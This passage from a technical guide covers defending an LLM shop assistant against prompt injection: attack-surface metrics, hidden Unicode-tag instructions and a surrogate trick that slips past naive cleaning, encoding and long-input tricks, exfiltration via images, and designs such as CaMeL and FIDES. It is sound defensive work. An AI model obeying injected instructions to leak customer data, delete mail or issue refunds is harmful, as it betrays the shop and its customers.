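Following a security checklist on Windows NT 4.0 reduced the score from 598.3 to 395.4, and machines locked down this way escaped the Code Red worm. The score only compares versions or configurations of one system that face the same threats, so Howard and his co-authors thought it would be a mistake to use it to compare Windows with Linux. They also warned against reading too much into the total, which adds unlike things together. A system with many open sockets and few weak accounts could score the same as one with few open sockets and many weak accounts.

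Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later developed a more systematic measure in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They counted the methods through which data enters or leaves a system, the channels through which outsiders connect to it, and the stored data items that outsiders can influence or read. Each of these resources, r, contributes the ratio d(r)/e(r), where d is the damage an attacker could do with it and e is the effort needed to access it. For a method, they estimated damage from the privileges it runs with, and effort from the access rights a caller needs. They summed the ratios separately for methods, channels and data.

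Some of this carries over to language models. The shop can compare its assistant before and after a cut, and the ratio of potential damage to attacker effort suggests sensible priorities. Anyone can email the shop with almost no effort, and the refund function can spend the shop's money.

Adding up separate contributions suits an operating system better than an agent. Two Windows services usually have different bugs, so removing one service removes its bugs. The assistant's entries all lead to the same model, so an attacker can still reach its flaw through the others after one is closed. The harm also comes from combining an entry with an outward channel, so with three entries, a fourth channel would add three leak paths. Howard and his co-authors acknowledged that their sum ignored interactions between services and channels, which matter most in an agent.

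The attacker's effort is also hard to estimate. A developer can tell from access rights who can send the model text, but not how hard it is to write an injection that works, which depends on the model and can change with each version. Momcilovic and colleagues' doubts about mapping a frozen model's attack surface therefore hold for the possible wordings of an injection, but a small application has few enough tools to list and check by hand.

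Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a measure for agents that counts the risky tools the model can see at each step and weights them by severity. A reversible change, such as moving a file, has a weight of 1, and an action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as sending money, has a weight of 4. Read-only tools score zero. An agent that only needs to summarise an email scores badly if it can also see tools for sending and deleting mail. The measure is easy to apply, but Iyer and Babu note that scoring each tool separately misses tools that are dangerous only in combination. A hurried developer might also mistake page fetching for a read-only tool and score it zero.

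### Two working rules

Rules of thumb can help developers spot dangerous combinations of capabilities without mapping every path from attacker to harm. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because an attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending the data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this kind of attack had worked, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot. The vendors usually fixed the problem by closing the channel that let data out. Several of them train their own models, which suggests that closing that channel is quicker than retraining, even for a company that can do both.

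The shop's assistant has the full trifecta. Two parts are visible in its permissions. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which looks for dangerous combinations among add-ons for agents, checks for those two automatically. It treats the third part, exposure to untrusted content, as the way an attack arrives. To find that exposure, a developer has to ask who could have written each thing the model reads.

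The trifecta covers only the theft of data, so it doesn't help with refunds. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It says that an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. "Changes state" covers issuing refunds, deleting files and altering records.

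Meta's example is a bot that manages someone's personal inbox. The owner can let it read mail only from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. But the shop's assistant has to read mail from strangers and needs access to orders to tell customers where their parcels are, so the shop has to restrict what the assistant sends and does. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then gain access to internal data once its ability to communicate is turned off. Communication has to stay off because any instructions the agent picked up on the web are still in the model's context.

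Willison welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because it covers more than data theft. He soon objected that the rule treats an agent with no private data as safe even if it takes untrusted input and can change state. Such an agent can still do harm. For example, an assistant with no access to orders could send fraudulent messages from the shop's own address. The rule covers the refunds only if the developer counts the payment system as sensitive, which is the safer assumption.

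The rule can also fail when agents work in teams. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a firm's suppliers. One agent could read suppliers' emails but could not pay anyone, and another could make payments but had no access to the inbox. Hidden text in an email could still pass from agent to agent as each handed on its work. Each agent can therefore satisfy the rule while the team breaks it, so a developer should apply the rule to the team as a whole.

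### Why the number of paths is not the risk

Three cuts change the shop's map as follows, with each row adding to the one above.

| Cut | Entries | Outward channels | Leak paths | Refund paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Remove page fetching | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Turn off images | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Limit lookups to the verified sender's own orders | 2 | 1 | 2, neither of which reaches other customers' data | 2 |

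Removing page fetching cuts the most paths because an attacker can use a web page both to get instructions in and to get data out. The limit on lookups doesn't reduce the number of paths, but it protects other customers more than either earlier cut. The sender's own details can still leak. For example, a customer might attach a document written by someone else, who hid an instruction in it for the assistant to mail the customer's address to a third party. The shop can prevent this by letting the assistant reply only to the sender. The refund paths need a separate cut, such as having a member of staff approve each refund.

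The first two cuts remove seven of the nine paths, or 78%, but they may reduce the risk of a leak by much less, because an attacker needs only one path and the simplest, from an incoming email to an outgoing one, is still open. Suppose an injection works 2% of the time on each path. If the results were independent, an attacker who tried every path once would succeed at least once about 17% of the time with nine paths and 4% with two. But the same model handles all of them, so wording that works in an email will probably work in an attachment too. In that case, the number of paths makes little difference.

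The count also depends on how the developer draws the map. If the shop listed PDF and Word attachments separately, it would count 12 leak paths without having changed anything. A path that exposes 50,000 customers also counts the same as one that exposes a single order.

*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on the model, even when the available routes are the same. Four models were given the same tools, 15 tasks and six injections, with 90 runs for each model. The attacks succeeded in 68.9% of runs with GPT-4o and 50.0% with GPT-4o mini, but in 1.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adaptive attacks might have succeeded more often, as they did in Google's tests of Gemini.

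Hossain and Haldar also tested whether an agent is safer when more steps separate the injected text from the sensitive action. In a typical run, the two were 23 steps apart, but only 12 apart when counted along the logged links between events. The linked path can be shorter because an agent might, for example, save a note at step 6 and read it again at step 24, just before sending an email. A long gap between reading and acting is therefore poor protection. However, the difference between the two counts did not predict which attacks on the OpenAI models succeeded. The developer still needs tests to find out how often attacks succeed, because maps and logs only show where they could travel.

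### Which cut to make first

Research offers little help in deciding which paths to cut first. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* and found 3.9 times as much work on attacks as on defences. Only 4.7% of the papers dealt with weaknesses in how agents act, such as the misuse of tools. The order below is therefore based mostly on engineering judgement.

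The first consideration is whether a cut is certain to close the path. If the shop deletes the page-fetching tool and blocks web requests at the network, the assistant can't fetch a page whatever the model outputs, whereas a filter for suspicious addresses could miss some.

A cut is also more useful the more variants of the attack it stops. Blocking the sender of a malicious email works only until they open another account. Blocking attachments stops every attack that arrives in one, but not the same words in the body of an email. Limiting lookups to the sender's own orders protects other customers however the attack is worded, wherever it enters, and whichever way the data would leave. Cuts near the harm tend to stop more variants, and they often disrupt the application less. For example, a shop has to read its customers' emails, but it can easily do without images on a console.

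The developer should only then compare how much functionality each cut would remove, how quickly it can take effect and how easily someone can reverse it.

| Cut | What the shop loses | Time needed | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off images | Pictures on the staff console | Minutes | Change a setting |
| Remove page fetching | Automatic answers from courier pages | Minutes to hours | Restore the tool |
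| Have staff approve refunds | Instant refunds | Hours to days | Remove the approval step |
| Limit lookups to the sender's own orders | Help for customers who write from another address | Days | Possible, but seldom desirable |

The shop can estimate from its records what it would lose by making each cut. If the assistant opened a web page for only 2% of last month's emails, staff can probably handle those themselves. It also matters how easily a cut can be reversed, because the provider may repair the model, and a cut that is hard to undo can remain after it is no longer needed. Some cuts are worth keeping even after a repair, such as preventing the assistant from reading one customer's orders while answering another, which it never needed to do.

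This order can change during an attack. If someone is already extracting data, the shop should make a crude cut within minutes, even if the application loses a lot of functionality, and replace it with a narrower one when there is time to build it.

### Switching the feature off

Sometimes the developer should switch off the whole assistant. This closes every path, including those missing from the map, so it makes most sense when the developer doesn't yet understand the attack. It is also the right choice when the remaining cuts would remove most of what the feature is for, or when one successful attack would do damage that nobody could undo. Leaking an address is damage of this kind, but issuing a refund may not be, because the shop may be able to recover the money.

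Temporarily switching off the assistant is often less disruptive than it first appears. If the assistant saves two hours of staff time a day, a five-day shutdown adds ten hours of work, probably less than the shop would need to write to every customer about a leak. If the provider has no fix planned, that extra work recurs every week, so a permanent, narrower cut is the better choice.

OpenAI recommends that companies prepare an emergency way to disable risky capabilities, and that responders disable the narrowest capability whose removal will contain the incident. The shop might stop the assistant from sending anything but let it keep drafting replies for staff, as long as images and page fetching are off. OpenAI also notes that stopping an agent doesn't cancel the credentials it has already received, so the shop also has to revoke the assistant's access to the mail server, the order database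 and the payment system.

It also needs enough people to answer the emails. OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can lead people to use less well-governed tools. If staff at the shop start pasting customers' messages into their own chatbot accounts, they will open new paths that aren't on the map.

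## Limiting what reaches the model

The shop can keep some attacks from reaching the model without switching the assistant off. Before the model reads an input, ordinary code can check which characters it contains, how long it is, what kind of file it came in, who sent it and how often they write. These checks give exact results, but they can't determine whether a sentence in a customer's email is a complaint or an instruction aimed at the model. Only a filter can attempt that, and it may get it wrong.

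A short injection in plain English will pass most checks on the form of the input. These checks are still worth having because each one completely blocks one route of attack, whatever the model does, and many take only hours to build.

### Menus, files and senders

The strictest limit is to replace free text with choices. The shop could move refund requests from email to a web form that asks for an order number, an item from that order and one of eight reasons. The model then receives the order's details and the shop's wording of the reason, so it reads nothing the customer wrote in the request. The server has to check each value, because an attacker can submit data without using the form. The order details also must not include text that a customer typed earlier, such as a delivery note, because that text could contain an injection.

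The list doesn't help customers whose problem isn't on it. The shop can give them a free-text box, provided that what they write goes to a staff member and not to the model.

The shop can also accept fewer kinds of file. It needs to check a file's contents as well as its name, because anyone can rename a file. If it accepts only PDFs and photographs, spreadsheets with hidden sheets never reach the assistant. But a PDF can carry an injection as easily as an email, and so can a photograph of a printed note if the model reads images. PDFs can also contain words that readers can't see, as the recruitment firm found. Software can turn each page into an image and read the text back, which leaves out white text on a white background but misreads some letters. Developers who used Gemini needed a measure like this after Google declined to treat hidden text in emails as a security bug.

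Limits on sources work best when the developer knows everyone who should use the agent. GitHub's coding agent, which changes software on request, responds only to users with write access to the project, according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*. The shop can't limit its users this way because its customers are strangers, but it can restrict page fetching to the websites of the couriers it uses.

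However, an agent may also read text that the person giving it the task did not write. eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* describes an attack on another GitHub assistant, Copilot Chat. The attacker hid a prompt in an invisible comment on a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. When a legitimate developer asked about the pull request, the assistant read the comment and worked with that developer's permissions. A rule about who may use the assistant would not have stopped this. For its coding agent, GitHub also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from what users write. The shop has a similar problem, because a courier's tracking page might display a note that an attacker wrote.

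### A crude filter first, retraining last

Momcilovic and colleagues based their staged plan on an example about characters. The plan starts with a crude filter and ends with retraining. The filter blocks prompts that contain types of character considered risky, and the engineer then tests it on harmless and adversarial prompts and adjusts it. Momcilovic and colleagues also propose keeping the attack success rate for each set of characters in a central database, where software can look up the latest values.

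The example draws on *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* by Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024). They mostly attacked the chat version of Meta's Llama-2-7B with an optimiser that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string and keeps the swaps that make the desired reply more likely. The method requires access to the model's weights. In one experiment, they searched for strings that would make the model repeat its system prompt despite an instruction to keep it secret. They also restricted the optimiser to particular kinds of characters. The last column below gives the average share of the system prompt that the model's replies reproduced.

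| Characters allowed in the attack | Tokens available to the optimiser | System prompt reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII (basic English letters, digits and symbols) | 25,420 | 69% and 73%, for two strings |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 82% |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 80% |
| Chinese | 700 | 63% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that optimisation attacks of this kind work less well on larger and newer models.

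Even in 2024, the figures gave little reason to ban a script. A filter that blocked Chinese characters would have stopped the least successful string in the table, but the ASCII strings would still have recovered about 70% of the system prompt. No single list of risky characters would have suited both this attack and one in which Geiping and colleagues tried to make a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund, because the results depended on the attacker's aim. In the refund attack, their ASCII strings succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas a string with no letters succeeded less than 10% of the time.

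A rule designed for one script can also fail on another. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest challenge that put a backslash before every character of the input. The backslashes split English words into separate letters, which made instructions hard for the model to understand. Competitors got around the rule by writing in Chinese, in which one character can stand for a whole word.

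Listing the characters a field accepts is safer than listing the ones it rejects, and the list should be as short as the field's purpose allows. A field that accepts only a ten-digit order number has no room for an instruction, but a message box that rejects only Chinese characters still accepts instructions written in any other script.

Because the shop can't retrain the model, it may depend on the filter for years. It can start testing the new rule on the first day by running it over last month's emails, without blocking any, to see which genuine customers the rule would have stopped.

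### Unicode tag characters

Banning a set of characters makes more sense when people rarely use them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, reserves a block of 128 positions for tags, from U+E0000 to U+E007F. Its designers meant the tags to mark a text's language. The block mirrors ASCII, so each English letter has a counterpart whose number is higher by a fixed amount.

Almost no font draws tag characters, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), so a person can't see them. A language model doesn't need a font, because a program called a tokenizer converts the character numbers into tokens for it. The tokenizers of several leading models keep tag characters, so those models can read a sentence written in them. Security researchers have shown since 2024 that some will also follow instructions written this way.

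*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. An attacker sends an ordinary-looking long message containing an instruction to delete the whole inbox, written in invisible Unicode tag characters. The user sees nothing wrong and asks for a summary. The assistant writes one and may also empty the inbox.

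How often this works depends on the model and its tools. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave five models trivia questions containing invisible instructions to answer with a different word. Without tools or any hint about the encoding, the models complied at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running Python code but still no hint, they complied between 0% and 11% of the time. With the tool and instructions for decoding the text, the most susceptible models complied almost every time. The shop's assistant can't run code, and someone who can only email the shop can't put decoding instructions in the system prompt, as Graves did. The danger to the shop is therefore probably small, but removing it takes very little effort.

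Deleting every character in the tag range in a single pass through the text can fail in Java. Java stores text in 16-bit units, and a tag character takes up two of them, a high surrogate and a low surrogate. An attacker can place a stray high surrogate before a complete tag character and a stray low surrogate after it. When the cleaning code deletes the complete character, the two stray surrogates form a new tag character, which reaches the model because the code has already passed that point.

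AWS therefore repeats the cleaning until a pass leaves the text unchanged. The loop always ends because each pass that changes the text shortens it. The code also deletes stray surrogates, since some models can combine them. In Python, one pass is enough because the language doesn't combine surrogates this way. In either language, the shop should clean the text after decoding emails and extracting text from attachments, just before sending it to the model, because decoding can produce new tag characters.

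Removing tag characters affects little legitimate text. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales use them to identify the country, so after cleaning, the model receives a plain black flag. The Java sample also deletes some rare Chinese characters, a side effect AWS doesn't mention, because it checks for stray surrogates using only the last 16 bits of each character's number. A developer can fix this by checking the whole number.

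The rule misses several other ways to hide text. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) uses Unicode's 256 variation selectors, which lie outside the tag range. These invisible characters normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. Graves also tested a code that uses two zero-width characters as 0 and 1. With the Python tool and a hint, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed instructions hidden in this code about 70% of the time but almost never followed those hidden in tags, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 followed those in tags every time. A developer who changes providers may therefore be vulnerable to a different encoding.

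Deleting every zero-width character would damage ordinary writing, because Indic scripts and many emojis depend on them. Graves recommends targeting the patterns the encodings use. The two-character code needs eight invisible characters for each hidden letter, so the shop could delete only long unbroken runs of them. An attacker could respond by spreading the characters out.

Attackers can also encode text so that it is visible but unreadable to most people. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 and Morse code, and notes that one encoding can be put inside another. Trying to detect every encoding would slow the application and block harmless product codes and pieces of software. AWS instead suggests letting encoded input through by default and checking what the model produces.

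Most attackers don't seem to encode their injections. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 web pages containing injections, most of which a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites. They classified only 17 of the injections as relying on encoding. The collection probably undercounts hidden text, because an injection had to appear in every version of the page, including a screenshot. Even so, a shop that has removed tag characters should expect most injections to be written in ordinary words.

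### Languages and scripts

The main objection to limits on characters is that many of them affect legitimate users. A rule that accepts only Latin letters would block emails in Greek, Arabic or Korean, and even an English email from a customer who signs in another script. A script rule can be a constraint, but a language rule is a filter because software has to infer which language a message is in. English and Dutch use the same letters, so the software has to rely on the words, and it can easily be wrong when a message is short or mixes languages.

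Neither kind of rule is likely to stop many injections. In the collection that Chen and colleagues assembled, 89% of the injections were at least partly in English, but 22% of the pages contained no English. An English-only rule would have blocked those pages even when they contained no injection. It would have stopped the injections on them only by blocking the pages themselves, and an attacker could still have put an English injection on an English page.

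A script rule is easier to justify while the shop knows of an attack that depends on particular characters, and the rule can then be narrow. Suppose an attack needs characters that the shop's English-speaking customers never use. The shop could send emails containing those characters to a second copy of the assistant, which can draft replies for staff but can't look up orders or issue refunds. Customers who write in the affected script would still get an answer, but more slowly. Code has to choose between the two copies before either model reads the email, since an injection could otherwise influence the choice.

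A simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) supports making such limits conditional. It rated agents' actions for severity from 0 to 10. When a person had to approve every action rated 3 or higher, ordinary tasks needed 0.93 approvals on average. When the threshold was 8, and dropped to 3 only after the agent had read untrusted text, they needed 0.56. Average harm from a fully compromised model did not increase (0.26 under the blanket rule and 0.21 under the conditional one). The simulation relied on assumptions about how quickly reviewers tire and how often ordinary work involves untrusted text, so the saving in a real application could be quite different. The shop's assistant reads strangers' emails all day, so a condition based on untrusted text would nearly always apply. A condition based on what the assistant can do would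 affect fewer customers.

### Length, turns and repeated attempts

Some attacks work better when the input is longer. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests much less often as the surrounding text grew, even when all the added text was harmless.

Long inputs also weaken the classifiers that many developers put in front of a model. In *LongGuard* (2026), the share of unsafe inputs that such classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points when the inputs became 128 times longer. Most of the loss came from diluting the unsafe passage with harmless text. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the extra space, the share caught fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Capping input length can therefore make these classifiers more reliable.

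The shop can set the cap from its own records. If 99% of its emails have fewer than 500 words, it could send longer ones to staff. It shouldn't cut them off at 500 words instead, because an attacker can put the injection in the first line. The cap also has to cover the combined length of the email, attachments, web pages and earlier messages, or an attacker could move the extra text into an attachment.

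No practical limit on email length will stop a short attack. Geiping and colleagues made several models swear with strings of 8 or 16 tokens, and an injection in plain English can fit in one sentence.

A cap on turns limits how far a conversation can build up. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to five turns per session and 50 per day. Long sessions had tended to confuse the model, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. The cap affected relatively few people, since Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits*). Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day (Comeau,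 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*).

Microsoft capped the length of Bing conversations because the chatbot behaved strangely, but a cap can also stop jailbreaks that build up to a forbidden request over many turns. The application has to clear the conversation at the limit, as Bing did, or an attacker could continue from the same point in a new session.

Some attacks also become more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues tested injections from their collection against seven agents, and the original wording succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the wording after each failure, it succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% against Kimi K2. Kurakin and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in 87% of their scenarios but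 320 attempts in 66%.

If the shop's assistant answers at most five emails a day from each customer, 64 attempts take 13 days and 320 take 64 days. That gives staff time to notice a customer who keeps sending odd messages. But an attacker with 64 email addresses could make the 64 attempts in one day. The shop can make this more expensive by letting the assistant answer only addresses that have placed an order. It can also limit the total number of emails from new customers.

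An attacker can also rent the model that the shop uses, build an imitation of its assistant, and send the shop only an injection that works on the imitation. OpenAI's GPT‑Red tried its attacks on an imitation before it attacked the office vending machine. A rate limit helps much less against such an attacker, although the injection may need further attempts on the real assistant.

### What each limit removes and who pays

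| Limit | What it removes for certain | What it leaves open | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus and fixed-format fields | Free text from an attacker in those fields | Free text elsewhere, including old notes in records | Customers whose problem isn't on the list |
| File types | All other types of file | Injections in the types that remain | Customers who have only another type of file |
| Trusted sources | Input that comes directly from anyone else | Outsiders' text on a trusted page, and hijacked accounts | New customers and other unknown senders |
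| No Unicode tag characters | Instructions written in tag characters | Other invisible characters, visible encodings and plain text | People who use the English, Scottish or Welsh flag emoji |
| Permitted scripts | Text in any other script | The same instruction in a permitted script | Customers who write or sign their names in other scripts |
| Length | Attacks that need more text than the cap allows | Short injections | Customers with complicated problems, and the staff who answer them |
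| Turns | Attacks that need a longer conversation | Short attacks, and new sessions | Users with long tasks |
| Rate | Attempts above the limit from one account | Attacks from many accounts, and practice on a copy | Customers who need to write often |

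## Limiting what the model can read, do and send

Some injections will get past the input checks, so the shop should apply Brauchler's test and plan its permissions as though an attacker already controlled the model's output. Permissions can contain such an attacker because the model only produces text. To look up an order, it writes a tool's name and inputs, and the application's code controls whether the call runs.

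Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Few useful applications fully meet that standard, but ordinary permissions can bring them much closer.

### Common limits and how they go wrong

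Removing a tool is the surest limit. The developer deletes the function that carries out the call and revokes any credential it used. A common mistake is to delete only the description that the model sees, or to tell the model not to use the tool. If the code still accepts the call, an attacker who guesses the tool's name can get the model to make that call. Removal also fails if a more general tool can do the same job. For example, an assistant that can run shell commands can still fetch pages after its page-fetching tool is removed. Checkpoints can have similar gaps. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Progent* that one version of their permission system, which sits between an agent and outside tool servers, can't control tools built into the agent.

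The assistant only needs to look up orders, not change them, so the shop should give it a database account with read-only access. The database will then reject any change, even if the shop's own code has a bug. Developers sometimes call a tool read-only when the account behind it can still write. They may also forget that fetching a web page can send data out. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested injected instructions to fetch an attacker's address with a read-only tool. These attacks succeeded in 85 of 168 attempts against undefended agents and in 21 against agents using Progent with its standard list of always-permitted read tools. None succeeded against CapLite, their own system, which checks the destination of every read.

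The shop needs a credential scoped to one customer to limit lookups to the sender's own orders. When an email arrives, the server authenticates the sender's address, finds the customer's record and issues a token that opens only that record and expires after the reply. The usual mistake is to let the model supply the customer number while the lookup runs under an account that can read every order. An injection can then reach another customer's orders just by changing the number. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) lists excessive privilege among the failures behind real attacks on Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

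Limiting permissions is harder for an agent that accepts any request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in a software project, and then to summarise it. Only the first task needs write access, to a single comment box. But when the agent's permissions have to change, its context already contains text from strangers, which could influence the change.

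Human approval suits actions that the shop needs but can't safely automate, such as large refunds. The code holds the request until a staff member approves it. The approval screen should show the order, amount and payee from the request itself, and the code should carry out exactly what the person approved. If the screen shows only the model's explanation, an attacker can make the model write a reassuring one. Another common error is asking for approval too often. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The shop could refund small amounts automatically, up to a daily total, and ask staff only about the rest.

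A developer can limit where data goes by fixing the allowed destinations in advance. The code that sends mail can ignore any address the model suggests and reply only to the customer who wrote. For web requests, a firewall can permit a short list of sites. The list fails if an attacker can read what arrives at a permitted site. This can happen if anyone can open an account there, or if a listed domain has expired and is for sale, as happened with Salesforce. Permitting a type of traffic protects even less than permitting a list of sites. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a firewall allows email, an injection can still send private data in a plausible message.

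The staff console should also display the model's output as plain text. Many interfaces turn certain punctuation into links and images, and browsers request images automatically. In the CamoLeak attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, such requests carried the stolen data. The shop's console shows links as text but still loads images, which is a common but incomplete defense. Even a link shown as text can trigger a request if someone pastes it into a chat program that automatically previews links.

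### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI combines several of these limits in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for large organisations, schools and healthcare customers. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

The setting targets the last step of a data theft, when a request carries private data out of OpenAI's network.

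| Feature | What changes in Lockdown Mode | Outbound request it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only cached pages | Live requests whose addresses could contain private data |
| Images | Replies may not show images, and ChatGPT can't retrieve them from the web | Image requests to an attacker's server |
| Deep research and agent mode | Both are off | Requests to the sites they would visit |
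| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Users can't give its code network access | Requests from code the model wrote |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but users can upload them | Requests to the sites hosting the files |
| Connected apps | Personal accounts lose live access and any write actions that conflict with the setting; administrators choose the apps in managed workspaces | Calls to outside services, and changes an attacker could see |

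Cached browsing still lets the model read some web pages. ChatGPT looks for a page in OpenAI's cache, so an attacker's server never receives the address the model wrote, although the page may be out of date or missing. Similarly, the shop's code could take the tracking number from the order, get the parcel's status from the courier and pass it to the model, which would then never need to write a web address.

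OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises administrators of managed workspaces against enabling any action in an untrusted app, or write actions in a trusted app unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but the app may still supply the data that an attacker wants to steal. An administrator could therefore turn on Lockdown Mode and still let ChatGPT post confidential figures to a channel that the company's suppliers can read.

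OpenAI doesn't claim that the setting stops prompt injection. An instruction in a cached page or an uploaded file still reaches the model and can make its answer wrong. Data might still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The setting leaves memory, file uploads and conversation sharing unchanged, and users can turn it off for a single chat. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own list of permitted domains. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that users can't combine the setting with Developer Mode.

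OpenAI trains its models to resist injections, but its Lockdown Mode still disables features when OpenAI can't offer strong deterministic guarantees of data safety. A developer who can't retrain the model has even more reason to use such limits. Lockdown Mode is a setting on ChatGPT accounts, though, so developers who use the API have to build their own version.

### Designs that keep more of the function

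Several designs let an agent act after reading untrusted text without letting that text determine the action. The simplest is to fix the plan first. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. Before reading anything, the assistant commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the manager. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the contents of the email.

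The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, for example, ordinary code stores it in a variable. The privileged model can then write "send the report to $VAR" without reading the address, and the code fills it in when it runs the call.

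CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea. The privileged model writes a short Python program for the whole task. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the developer's rules before each tool call. One rule might forbid emailing a document to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that this design guarantees that untrusted data can't add a branch to the program, though it can affect which branch runs.

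These designs rely on the person who gives the agent its task being trustworthy. But the shop's requests arrive as emails from strangers, so its only trusted instruction is the standing one to answer customers. A planner with no access to an email's contents has no basis for choosing between looking up a parcel and offering a refund.

Typed data passing can avoid this problem. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model pass information to the privileged one only as whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed list. For the shop, the quarantined model could return an order number and one of eight kinds of request. The code should also limit the length of each number, since a long one could encode text.

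Jacob and colleagues tried this on agents that shopped online, scheduled meetings and fixed software bugs. The shopping agent's quarantined model reduced each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supported the product and how relevant it was. The attack success rate fell to zero for all three agents. That result doesn't cover misleading data, which Jacob and colleagues don't count as prompt injection. A fake review could still score 10 and lead the agent to choose a bad product.

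FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels data and tracks the labels. One label is for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another is for confidentiality, which can be the set of people allowed to read the data. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

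Code checks the labels before each action. A rule for sending messages might require that only trusted data influenced the choice of recipient, but allow untrusted text in the body. FIDES also hides untrusted results in variables, so the agent can read an inbox without immediately losing permission to act. Suppose a user asks it to schedule a meeting if anyone has requested one. An isolated model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The developer can write a rule that allows this, because a yes or no gives an attacker only one bit of influence.

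Progent adds a list of permitted calls for each task without changing how the agent usually works. If a user asks an agent to do what Alice's to-do email says, the first policy permits only a search for that email. After the agent reads it, a model proposes a new policy, perhaps adding permission to read recent messages and post a summary on Slack. A logic solver then checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one didn't. If it does, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect automatically. An injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox would need a new permission, which the approver can refuse. In tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of updates needed approval.

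### What the tests found

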